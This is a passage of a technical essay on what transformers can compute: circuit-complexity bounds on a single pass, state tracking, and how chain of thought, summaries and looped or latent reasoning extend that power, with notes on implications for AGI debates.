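A complete theory of what transformers can compute would not settle several of the disagreements, such as whether a definition of AGI should include a body, whether a test leaked into the training data, or whether a slow learner can be as intelligent as a fast one. It would be more relevant to the ARC-AGI-3 gap, where a model with the same weights performed very differently when given different access to its earlier work. A theorem about a single pass through the model does not apply to either score, because both harnesses ran the model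 many times and carried text forward between runs.

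## What one pass through a transformer cannot compute

A transformer processes all positions within a layer in parallel, so in a single pass only the layers have to run one after another. Some problems seem to need a chain of dependent steps that grows with the input, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers should fail on them once the input is long enough. Researchers turn this intuition into theorems by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which also compute in parallel and whose depth theorists have studied for decades.

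### Circuits, depth and majority gates

A Boolean circuit passes its input bits through a network of gates with no loops. A NOT gate flips a bit, an AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half are. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the number of steps the circuit needs if all gates on the same level work at once.

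Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every input length takes a family of circuits, one per length. Three classes of problems matter here, and all of them require the circuits' size to stay below a polynomial in the input length n.

- AC0 circuits have the same depth at every length and use NOT, AND and OR gates, which may have any number of inputs.
- TC0 circuits also have a fixed depth, but may use majority gates as well.
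- NC1 circuits use NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates, and their depth may grow in proportion to log n.

Theorists usually require uniformity, which means that a simple program can write out the circuit for any given input length. Without this condition, someone could number all Turing machines and let the circuit for length n output 1 if machine n halts and 0 if it doesn't. The family would then solve an uncomputable problem, even though each circuit is trivial and would always give the same output.

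Fixed-depth circuits can compute parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of 1s, with majority gates but not without them. An NC1 circuit can find the parity of each pair of bits and then keep combining the results in pairs, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 bits. A TC0 circuit needs no more levels for a million bits than for ten. For each number k, it tests whether at least k inputs are 1, which a majority gate can do with some constant inputs added. Exactly k inputs are 1 if "at least k" is true and "at least k + 1" is false, and an OR over all even values of k gives the answer. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity or majority, as Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s.

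TC0 is therefore a larger class than AC0, and it is contained in NC1. It is still fairly powerful. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, lists problems it contains, including multiplying and dividing very long numbers and adding or multiplying n of them together.

### From layers to gates

The proof that a transformer's single pass stays within TC0 replaces the model with a circuit, one piece at a time. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the method, and Chiang works out the arithmetic. For an input of n tokens, the construction treats each layer as follows:

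1. Computing queries, keys and values takes a fixed number of multiplications and additions per position. A small circuit does this for one position, and n copies side by side do it for all of them.
2. Another small circuit multiplies a query by a key to get a score. There are at most n² pairs of positions, so n² copies are enough.
3. The softmax needs the exponential of each score, the sum of up to n exponentials, and a division. The first terms of a Taylor series give each exponential accurately enough.
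4. The weighted average of the value vectors is another sum of up to n terms.
5. The feed-forward network takes a fixed number of operations per position, like the first step.

The circuit needs majority gates because it has to sum over n positions. Adding n single bits gives the number of 1s, and comparing that number with n/2 gives the majority. AC0 circuits cannot compute majority, so they cannot add n bits either. With majority gates, a circuit can add n numbers at a depth that does not depend on n.

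If c levels of gates are enough for one layer, a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth cL. Neither c nor L depends on the input length n, so the depth is fixed. The number of gates grows only as a polynomial in n. The argument doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so it applies to every model of this kind, regardless of training.

### Hard attention, soft attention and precision

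The first strong limits concerned a simplified transformer with hard attention, in which each attention head copies the value from the single position with the highest score instead of averaging over many. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that such a transformer cannot compute parity, or match brackets of two types, at every length. The proof fixes a small number of input symbols so that the first layer's heads attend to them and ignore most of the others. Repeating this for each layer leaves an output that depends on only a few of the unfixed symbols. But flipping any one bit of a string changes its parity, so on long inputs the transformer must get some strings wrong.

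As with finite-state machines, the limit on matching brackets applies only when nesting can be arbitrarily deep. Yao, Peng and colleagues showed in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) that a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers can recognise correct bracketing up to any fixed nesting depth D. Human language rarely nests clauses more than a few levels deep, so Hahn's result is compatible with models that handle ordinary grammar well.

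Real models use softmax attention, which can average over the whole input. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that softmax transformers can solve only problems in uniform TC0 if the number of bits per stored value grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. This assumption fits practical models fairly well, since numbering the positions in a 256,000-token window takes about 18 bits and models typically store values in 16 or 32 bits.

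Their proof left open whether a transformer with more exact arithmetic could do more. Chiang largely answered this question. He showed that the bound still holds with exact fractions for attention that averages equally over all positions with the highest score, provided the model leaves out layer normalisation (a rescaling step). The sum of n fractions can take up to about n times as many bits to write as each fraction, so L layers can multiply the number of bits by about n to the power L. Because L is fixed, this is still a polynomial, and TC0 circuits can handle it. For softmax attention, he proved the bound for any polynomial number of bits, which is far more than anyone would use. He also proved it for softmax attention with exact real numbers, as long as the outputs for "yes" and "no" do not get extremely close together on long inputs.

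| Attention | Precision | Single pass stays within |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (one position per head) | Any fractions | AC0 |
| Softmax, or equal average over the top scores | Fixed number of bits | AC0 |
| Softmax, or equal average over the top scores | Bits proportional to log n | TC0 |
| Equal average over the top scores | Exact fractions | TC0 |
| Softmax | Any polynomial number of bits | TC0 |

Deployed models use a fixed number of bits, so strictly speaking the tighter bound, AC0, applies to them. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) explains how fixed precision prevents a sum from counting occurrences of a value past some maximum. As small numbers are added to a running total, the total eventually stops changing, because each addition rounds back to the same value. The paper shows that encoder–decoder transformers with this kind of arithmetic, and without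 position information, can check whether a text contains exactly five copies of a token but not whether one token is more frequent than another. For texts too short for the rounding to matter, the TC0 bound describes deployed models better.

All of these results are upper bounds, so a transformer may still fail on a problem that falls within them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what a single pass can do with the behaviour of trained models. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that a task is easy. Parity, for example, is in TC0, but the small transformers in the experiments could not fit even their training examples. They did learn majority, which the theories based on hard attention rule out. The failure on parity also shows that a theory can correctly predict a failure for the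 wrong reason. Hahn's theorem shows that no suitable weights exist under hard attention, whereas these softmax models apparently failed because training did not find suitable weights.

### Five cups and a long list of swaps

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup at position 5. Someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 3, then those at 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, and finally 3 and 4. The ball stays at 5, moves to 3, stays there, and ends at 4. A finite-state machine with five states, one for each position, can follow the ball through any number of swaps. To track all five cups, it needs 120 states, one for each possible order.

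A list of swaps is also fully general, because any rearrangement is a series of swaps, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the same problem occurs in more familiar tasks, such as tracking five variables as a program swaps their values, or five people in a story as they trade coins. Sequences of chess moves can also rearrange five pieces in any way, so working out the final position from a list of moves is at least as hard as following the cups. The proof assumes a notation that gives only the starting and target squares of each move. The usual notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

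A circuit can combine the swaps in pairs instead of going through the list from start to end. It combines swap 1 with swap 2, swap 3 with swap 4, and so on. Each result is again one of the 120 possible rearrangements, so the circuit can combine the results in pairs too, until one is left. A list of 1,000 swaps takes ten rounds, and a list twice as long takes one more. This puts the problem in NC1. The question is whether some cleverer method needs only a fixed number of rounds, as the counting trick does for parity.

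Counting works for parity because the order of the bits makes no difference. The order of swaps does make a difference, but this alone does not make tracking cups hard, since TC0 circuits can follow four cups through a list of swaps of any length. The rearrangements of four items form a solvable group, which means that one can split the tracking into a few stages and handle each by counting, given the results of earlier stages. The rearrangements of five items form a non-solvable group, so tracking them cannot be split up in this way. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) states the two theorems behind this difference, that TC0 contains the tracking problem for every solvable group and that the problem is complete for NC1 for every non-solvable group, meaning that every other problem in NC1 reduces to it.

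The second theorem is due to David Barrington, who proved the case of five items in 1986. He showed how a sequence of shuffles can act as a logic gate. A bit x controls shuffle A, which is performed if x is 1 and skipped if x is 0. A bit y controls shuffle B in the same way. The sequence performs the shuffle for x, then the one for y, then undoes the one for x, then undoes the one for y. If either bit is 0, the shuffles cancel and the cups end where they began. If both bits are 1, the cups go through A, B, the reverse of A and the reverse of B, which need not cancel. The cups can therefore end up out of place exactly when x AND y is true.

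With five cups, A can be the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1 and B the cycle 1→3→5→4→2→1. The four shuffles together then produce the cycle 1→3→2→5→4→1. Like A and B, this is a single cycle through all five cups, so it can serve as an input to the next gate, and one can stack gates to any depth. One extra fixed shuffle turns a bit into its opposite, which gives NOT, and AND and NOT together give OR. The method fails with four cups or fewer because stacking enough gates produces a list of shuffles that always leaves the cups in place.

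Each level of gates makes the list at most about four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of roughly 4ᵈ shuffles. A circuit of depth log₂ n needs about n² shuffles, which is still manageable. Any NC1 circuit can therefore be evaluated by following five cups through a list of shuffles. If a TC0 circuit could follow the cups through any list, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

Researchers widely believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved it. As Merrill and colleagues point out, nobody has even proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. If the two classes do differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through lists of every length in a single pass. Under the same condition, such a transformer also cannot always work out in one pass whether a logical formula made of TRUE, FALSE, AND, OR and NOT is true. Chiang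 notes that softmax transformers can, however, check that the formula's brackets match.

Other limits depend on other conjectures. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a single pass cannot solve arbitrary systems of linear equations unless TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, which seems even less likely than TC0 and NC1 being equal. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) compares transformers with networks of computers that exchange messages, and bases its limits on the conjecture that such networks cannot decide in a few rounds of messages whether a graph is connected.

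So a single pass and a finite-state machine can each solve problems the other can't. Softmax transformers can match brackets to any nesting depth, which no finite-state machine can do. But a machine with only five states can follow the ball through sequences of any length, which a fixed-depth transformer apparently can't do. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) gives an even simpler case, a five-state machine that reads only 0s and 1s. A 0 moves each state to the next one around a ring of five. A 1 moves four of the states around a smaller ring and leaves the fifth where it is. Predicting this machine's final state is NC1-complete.

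### A limit that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit for transformers with several layers without relying on any unproved assumption. Their task is a chain of lookups. In a simple version, the prompt lists each company's city, then each person's employer, and finally names one person. The model has to give the city of that person's employer. It needs the list of cities last, but that list comes first in the prompt. Computation at each position can use only the text up to that point, so what the model computes while processing the list of cities cannot depend on the person's name.

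This version allows a shortcut. As the model processes each entry in the employer table, it can look back and find that person's city, so it has everyone's city before it reaches the name. Chen and colleagues block this by making each lookup after the first depend on an extra value that appears only at the end of the prompt. They also make each table much larger than the tables that come after it.

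The proof treats the parts of the prompt as players who exchange messages, with one round for each layer. The size of a message depends on the number of attention heads H, the size of each head's vectors d and the number of bits p. If the product Hdp is small compared with the prompt, many different tables produce the same messages. Chen and colleagues show, layer by layer, that the last position still receives identical messages for some tables that require different answers, so the model must be wrong on at least one of them.

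"Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer" concludes that a transformer with L layers cannot carry out L lookups in sequence, each depending on the result of the one before, if Hdp is at most n to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ. Here H is the number of attention heads, d is their dimension, p is the number of bits of precision, and n is the length of the input. A very narrow transformer can do the task with one more layer, and so can a one-layer model that writes out its intermediate results.

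The result is an advance in theory, but existing models are far from meeting its condition. For a single layer, Hdp must be at most the sixteenth root of the prompt length, which is about 2.4 for a prompt of a million tokens. A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has an Hdp of 65,536. The theorem would apply to it only for prompts of about 10⁷⁷ tokens, and each further layer makes the requirement stricter. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) contains an earlier result with a similar condition, which is that a single layer cannot combine two functions if they have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters.

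The theorem also does not settle the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Circuits of fixed depth can easily compute a chain of lookups with a fixed number of links, and the proof depends on the rule that positions can attend only to themselves and earlier positions. Chen and colleagues note that a similar bound for transformers without this rule would lead to a breakthrough on long-standing open questions about circuits.

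### Depth that grows with the input

The bounds for a single pass assume a fixed number of layers. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal let the number grow very slowly with the length of the input. They study looped transformers, which repeat the same block of layers, here about log₂ n times for an input of n tokens. Such a model can combine swaps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, as the NC1 circuit does. With one fixed set of weights, it can follow the cups through a list of any length, and the same method works for any finite-state machine.

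It can also decide whether a path connects two points in a network, by finding all pairs of points at most one link apart, then two, then four, and so on. Making the model wider is a poor substitute for this extra depth, because a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with n.

An ordinary transformer with many layers gets the same benefit up to a limited length. For finite-state machines, the construction uses 4 log₂ n + 5 layers for n symbols, with the logarithm rounded up, which allows 64 symbols at 32 layers and about 262,000 at 80. The paper's introduction gives limits of 107 and 440,000, which are too high because they omit the rounding.

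The limits for networks need a larger qualification, because the construction adds n³ blank tokens to the input as working space for a network of n points. The 128 points that 32 layers can handle would take more than two million tokens. A window of 256,000 tokens has room for only 63 points, so for this method the context window is a tighter limit than the number of layers.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but training also found solutions that follow the predicted pattern. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on sequences of rearrangements of five items and measured the longest sequence that the best model of each size could handle with at least 95% accuracy. That length doubled with about every 4.8 additional layers, while doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements.

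Transformers whose depth grows logarithmically with input length still cannot solve systems of linear equations or evaluate arbitrary circuits, unless every polynomial-time problem has a fast parallel solution, which most theorists doubt.

### Does the bound count against general intelligence?

This bound would imply a limit on AGI only if a single pass were the whole system. If the conjecture holds, the theorems show that no transformer can always give the exact answer to a long serial problem in the first token after the question. None of the definitions of AGI discussed earlier requires that ability.

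Merrill and Sabharwal state the main exceptions to these limits in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. The limits apply only to large enough inputs and exact solutions, though for some problems a similar limit holds for approximate ones. They no longer apply once a model reads its own earlier output, as every chatbot does from its second token onwards. Chain of thought removes the TC0 ceiling if the model writes enough intermediate text. Because the theorem covers the worst case, a model may still succeed on most of the cases people meet, for instance if a story describes only a few exchanges or restates who holds what.

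Humans would not do well under the same restriction. Nobody can look at a printed list of 1,000 swaps for half a second and say where the ball is. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so half a second allows something like a hundred sequential steps, roughly the number of layers in a large model. The comparison is only rough because the brain and a transformer are so different, but it gives no reason to think that human snap judgements are free of the limits of shallow computation.

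A person who reads the list from beginning to end can remember where the ball is, update its position after each swap, and know the answer as soon as the list ends. A transformer also takes in the whole list before it answers, but within a pass, the results of its upper layers at one position cannot feed into the lower layers at the next. If both must answer immediately after reading, a careful human has an advantage in principle that grows with the length of the list. But the human spends many minutes reading, and in that time a model could run thousands of passes and write down the ball's position after every swap.

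Older recurrent networks process text much like this reader, updating an internal state after every token. Merrill and colleagues found that a recurrent network with one layer could learn to track rearrangements. Developers moved to transformers partly because they process all positions in parallel, which makes training on large amounts of text much faster. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, which they call the parallelism tradeoff.

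The tradeoff depends on design details. Merrill and colleagues showed that S4 and Mamba, two newer architectures that also maintain a running state, remain within TC0. They also showed that letting each input token change how the state is updated removes this limit, and that the altered model can still run largely in parallel. Because the bound applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers, developers cannot expect greater width or more training data to fit arbitrarily long chains of reasoning into a single pass, so the intermediate results have to be stored somewhere between passes.

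## What intermediate text adds to a transformer's power

The text a model writes can store intermediate results. The top layer determines a token at the end of one pass, and the bottom layer reads it at the start of the next. A model with 32 layers has 32 sequential stages of computation if it answers immediately, and up to 32,000 if it first writes 1,000 tokens.

The model can track the ball under the five cups by writing down where it is after each swap. Each new position depends only on the previous one, which the model has just written, and the next swap, which it can look up in the prompt. A fixed number of layers can compute each position, however long the list of swaps is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that this method works for every finite-state machine and takes n + 1 generated tokens for an input of n symbols.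 Attention retrieves the next symbol, and the feed-forward network stores the machine's rule table.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this extra serial computation helps explain why chain of thought works in practice. It notes that models improve even when the worked examples in the prompt contain wrong steps, or when the prompt merely asks the model to think step by step. This suggests that the content of the steps accounts for only part of the benefit.

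### From a few tokens to unlimited text

How much a model gains depends on how many tokens it may write for an input of length n:

| Tokens written | Yes-or-no problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to n | All that a Turing machine solves in linear time, and none that need much more than n² steps |
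| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | All that a Turing machine can solve |

The first four rows assume that the number of bits per stored value grows in proportion to log n.

A logarithmic number of intermediate tokens adds very little to a transformer's power. For an input of n = 256,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 18. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model with logarithmically many intermediate tokens can solve only problems that need logarithmic memory. Li and colleagues tightened this bound to TC0, or to AC0 if precision is fixed. The tokens add so little because there are few possible texts of that length. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are 262,144 texts of 18 tokens, roughly as many as there are tokens in the input, and a circuit can test all of them at once. For each text, it checks in parallel whether every token is the one the model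 would have written at that point, and it takes the answer from the only text that passes. A larger vocabulary raises the number of texts to a higher power of n, which is still polynomial.

With about n tokens, a model can follow the cups and carry out any other computation that a Turing machine finishes in linear time. Attention sets the upper limit. To write each token, the model compares one query with the keys at all earlier positions, so n tokens take on the order of n² comparisons. An ordinary algorithm can do the same work in about n² steps, apart from logarithmic factors, so the model cannot solve any problem that requires much more time than that. Context-free grammars, for example, describe the syntax of most programming languages, and the best known general algorithms for parsing them take longer than quadratic time. Unless a roughly quadratic algorithm exists, a linear number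 of tokens is not enough to parse all of these grammars.

If the number of intermediate tokens can be any polynomial in n, the model can solve exactly the problems that are solvable in polynomial time. These include solving systems of linear equations, which seems to be out of reach even for transformers whose depth grows logarithmically. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They add that running a large model for so many passes is probably impractical.

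In the last row, nobody can fix the number of tokens in advance. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the model stops when it writes a special token, so on some inputs it may never stop, like a Turing machine.

Li and colleagues also proved that a model writing T tokens can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. Each token gives the output of one gate, and the position vectors specify which earlier tokens to combine. The circuit's wiring therefore has to be built into the model, and each input length may need a different model. Such a collection of models, like a non-uniform family of circuits, can formally solve even uncomputable problems. The result is useful because it holds at fixed precision, but it doesn't mean that any single transformer is more powerful than a Turing machine.

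### A Turing machine's run as text

A Turing machine overwrites its tape, while a language model can only add to its text. The simulation therefore uses the text as a log, in which each token records one move of the machine: the symbol it wrote, the direction in which it moved and its new state. Before each move, the model has to work out from the log which symbol is under the head. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline three steps:

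1. Add up all the head's past moves to find its current position.
2. Find the last time the head stood there.
3. Read off the symbol that the machine wrote at that time. If the head has never been there, take the symbol from the original input.

The rule table then determines the next token. The bracket-matching machine from the first section shows how this works. On the input (()), its first five moves are:

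| Move | Head's position | Last time there | Symbol read | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | never | ( from the input | keep (, right, "Find a closer" |
| 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | never | ( from the input | keep (, right, "Find a closer" |
| 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | never | ) from the input | write X, left, "Find its opener" |
| 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 | move 2 | ( | write X, right, "Find a closer" |
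| 5 | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 3 | move 3 | X | keep X, right, "Find a closer" |

At move 5, the third symbol of the prompt is still a closing bracket. If the model read the symbol from the prompt, it would match the same bracket twice. Instead, it reads in the log that the machine replaced this bracket with an X at move 3, so the head moves on to the fourth square.

Attention can carry out each step. For the sum, an attention head weights every logged move equally, which yields their average. Before move 5, the log contains +1, +1, −1 and +1. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the four moves gives 2, so the tape head is two squares to the right of where it started.

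The search for an earlier visit is harder, because the model has each position only as a fraction whose denominator depends on the length of the log. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a device they call the layer-norm hash. It represents a position q by the vector (q, 1, −q, −1), scaled to length one. Dividing all four numbers by the length of the log makes no difference after scaling, so the same position gets the same vector at any point in the log. The dot product of the vectors for positions q and k is

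(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 only if q = k. The highest attention score therefore goes to earlier visits to the same square, and a small extra term favours the latest of them. The value vector at that point supplies the symbol.

Each move of the machine takes one token, so the model needs t tokens for t moves and a few more to write the output. A single set of weights with a universal machine's rule table can run any program a user puts in the prompt. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves a result of this kind for a transformer whose size does not depend on the program or its input.

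### What the proofs assume

Jorge Pérez and colleagues first proved universality in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). Their transformer has a separate encoder for the input, uses hard attention and calculates with exact fractions. It also needs position vectors that contain the numbers i, 1/i and 1/i² for position i. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that these vectors conflict with layer normalisation, which prevents a vector from containing a number that grows without limit, as i does.

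Their own proof uses a decoder, the type of transformer behind today's chatbots, and needs no position vectors. But it assumes that layer normalisation can act on a chosen part of a vector and that a position cannot attend to itself. Both are small departures from standard models and matter less than the assumptions about precision and attention.

The layer-norm hash needs precise numbers because neighbouring squares get almost the same vector. For squares 100 and 101, the dot product is about five billionths less than 1. A 32-bit number rounds this to exactly 1, so the model can't tell the two squares apart. For squares q and q + 1, the gap is about 1/(2q⁴), so the number of bits has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of q. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) likewise find in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that rounding can break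 constructions of this kind at small context lengths, even with 32 bits.

The proof also uses hard attention that averages over ties, whereas real models use softmax. Multiplying all scores by a large constant makes softmax behave almost like hard attention. However, the gaps between scores shrink as the text gets longer, so the constant has to grow and the weights are no longer fixed. Jiang and colleagues proved that softmax transformers with fixed weights are universal, but their simulation needs exponentially many tokens.

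Brösamle and Eckstein keep the scores well apart by writing positions in binary, with one bit per vector entry. Before they convert their construction to softmax, every stored value is −1, 0 or 1. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. But the number of layers and the length of the vectors have to grow with the logarithm of the context length. They also wrote software that turns a Turing machine into a working transformer, and checked it on randomly chosen Turing machines.

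Low precision and softmax attention are therefore not serious obstacles to running long computations in text. However, Brösamle and Eckstein's result concerns a series of slowly growing models, each of which works only up to a certain length.

### Context for memory instead of time

In Merrill and Sabharwal's model, the intermediate text records every move the simulated Turing machine has made. If a program runs for a billion steps on a thousand squares of tape, the model has to keep a billion tokens in its context, although a thousand symbols would describe the tape.

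*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) removes this waste by treating the context window as a queue. Each token holds one tape symbol and the machine's state. At each step, the model reads the oldest token and writes an updated version at the end of the window, and the oldest token drops out. The window therefore always contains a complete copy of the tape. Attention only has to find a token at a fixed distance, so neither the number of parameters nor the precision has to grow.

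A fixed-size transformer with a window of length s can provably solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s, as long as s is at least the length of the input and there is no limit on how much text the model may write. In principle, a modest window is therefore enough for puzzles such as Sokoban, where the current position takes little memory to store but a solution may take an enormous number of steps.

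The method is slow because the queue turns in only one direction. If the machine's head moves one square to the left, nearly the whole tape has to pass through the window before the right symbol comes up. A program with a million steps and a thousand squares could take about a billion tokens. Li and Wang have since reduced the number of tokens per step from s, the number of squares, to about the k-th root of s, for any fixed k, by using more attention heads and layers. For a thousand squares and k = 3, this is about ten tokens per step, ignoring constant factors.

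Li and Wang argue that having to enlarge a model for longer inputs would be a basic obstacle to AGI, because an agent that keeps learning accumulates an ever longer history. Their proof shows that the weights don't have to grow, but the context window and the formula that encodes distances between tokens still do. With a fixed window, the model is still a finite-state machine.

They also suggest that a transformer could run Leonid Levin's universal search, which solves any search problem as fast as the best possible algorithm, up to a constant factor. In their view, a single fixed-size transformer could therefore, in principle, have a form of general reasoning ability. The constant factor makes this irrelevant in practice, because Levin's method tries all programs side by side and gives a program of l bits about 2⁻ˡ of the running time. Even a best program of only 100 bits would run about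 10³⁰ times more slowly than it would alone.

A cheaper way to save context is to let the model write summaries. In a summarised chain of thought, the model writes for a while, summarises where it has got to, and continues with only the summary in view. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that this needs a context proportional to the machine's memory, while the total number of tokens grows only in proportion to its running time. The main proofs compare as follows for a machine that runs for t steps and uses s squares of tape:

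| Proof | Attention | Bits per number | Size of the model | Context | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | Grow with log t | Fixed | t | t |
| Li and colleagues | Softmax | Fixed | Grows slightly faster than t | t log t | t log t |
| Li and Wang | Hard | Fixed | Fixed | s | t × s |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, full text | Softmax | Almost fixed | Grows with a power of log t | t | t |
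| Brösamle and Eckstein, summaries | Softmax | Almost fixed | Grows with a power of log s | s | t |

The summary in the theoretical result contains the entire tape, but a summary in ordinary language may leave out something the model needs later. The result is still consistent with GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, which were higher with a harness that condensed long conversations and kept the model's earlier reasoning.

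Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trying a number, working out its consequences and backtracking if it failed. Models that summarised the text solved very hard puzzles reliably, while models of the same size that kept all of it failed once it passed a certain length. Larger models coped with longer texts, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit precision made almost no difference. This agrees with their theory, in which size has to grow but precision needs to grow very little. However, they note that transformers are hard to train even to imitate finite-state machines.

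### How many tokens a problem needs

The same mathematics shows that some problems need a long text. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a model cannot follow the five cups with only logarithmically many tokens. More generally, Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limit shows that an ordinary algorithm can reproduce a model that writes t tokens on an input of length n in roughly (n + t)² steps. A problem that takes at least n⁶ steps therefore needs roughly n³ tokens or more, however the text is phrased, and a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps needs roughly 2 to the power n/2. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite Bavandpour and colleagues (2025), who calculated the minimum number of tokens for a range of natural problems, though for hard attention.

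*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) shows that no token limit that is a fixed power of n is enough for every problem. Raising the limit from r to r^(1+ε), for any ε > 0, lets the model solve some problems that it could not solve before. The theorem covers limits of at least n tokens and does not depend on any unproved conjecture about complexity classes.

The proof starts from a much coarser result, that n⁹ tokens are more powerful than n. This holds because models and Turing machines can simulate each other with a limited loss of time, and a Turing machine can solve more problems with more time. To narrow the gap, Le and his co-authors assume the opposite of what they want to prove, for example that n tokens can do everything that n¹·¹ tokens can. They take a problem that is solvable with n¹·² tokens and add filler symbols to its input until its length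 is about n¹·¹. The number of tokens needed is then only the new length to the power 1.1, so by assumption a number proportional to the new length is enough. A model can write the filler itself before it starts, so n¹·¹ tokens, and hence n tokens, are also enough for the original problem. Repeating the argument extends the assumption from n¹·² to n¹·⁴, then n¹·⁸ and so on. After seven rounds it has passed n⁹, which contradicts the coarser result.

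Le and colleagues prove that harder problems exist at every level, but their method does not show which everyday tasks are among them.

### Computation without words

A token carries little information from one pass to the next. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts its capacity at about 15 bits, compared with 40,960 bits for a vector of 2,560 16-bit numbers. In latent reasoning, the model passes such vectors on directly instead of turning them into tokens. One design, Coconut, feeds the final vector back in as if it were the next token. The looped transformers of the previous section are another such design.

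Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare how the two approaches evaluate a circuit. With text, the model computes one gate per token, so the number of tokens grows with the number of gates. A latent model can compute a whole level of gates at once, so the number of rounds grows only with the circuit's depth. Combining 1,000 swaps in pairs would take about 999 tokens of text, one per combination, but a latent model could do it in about ten rounds. However, the latent model needs vectors large enough to hold all the results on a level, and in Xu and Sato's proof their length grows with the size of the circuit.

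The comparison also showed an advantage for text. Writing text usually involves random choices of tokens, so a model can produce many samples and use them to estimate a quantity that is too hard to count exactly, such as the number of solutions to a set of constraints. The latent models in the comparison cannot do this because they are deterministic, so the advantage may disappear if latent models also make random choices.

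*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) combines the two methods. The model runs through the same layers L times before writing each token, which reduces both the context and the number of tokens by a factor of L compared with Li and Wang's queue. The proof assumes that the right intermediate results are already stored when generation starts, and Zhou and Lu do not prove that reading a prompt normally would store them. They also suspect that such a model would be hard to train, because ordinary next-token prediction gives no direct feedback on the hidden steps.

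The limit on serial steps depends on whether the results of one round of computation can enter the next, not on whether the model writes out its intermediate steps in words. A looped model may have done a lot of computation even if its visible text is short.

### Is every task costlier than one pass out of reach?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, are much more pessimistic. Their argument starts from the number of operations attention takes, about N² × d for a prompt of N tokens and vectors of length d. A small Llama model, for example, performed the same 109 billion operations on every 17-token prompt, whether the task was to explain renewable energy or solve an equation. They argue that if a task needs more operations than the model performs, the model cannot carry it out correctly and must "hallucinate",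 and that an agent built on such a model cannot check the result either. They rely on the time hierarchy theorem, which states that some problems solvable in a given time cannot be solved in substantially less.

This argument would be strong if the model produced its whole answer in one pass. Sikka and Sikka also consider reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. They believe these models face the same limit, though they call this an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis for later. They give two reasons, one about how much computation each step takes and the other about the number of steps.

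They say that each token still comes from the same basic operation, and that a single step may require more computation than this operation provides. The work per token is bounded, but the total grows with every token, and the time hierarchy theorem is about total time. The Llama model performs about 6.4 billion operations per token, so a thousand more tokens take at least 6.4 trillion. Each step can also be small enough for one pass, however difficult the overall problem is. In the Turing machine simulation, each step only computes a sum, looks up a value and applies a rule. A trained model may produce steps that are too large, but this is a weakness of that model and does not follow from the theorem.

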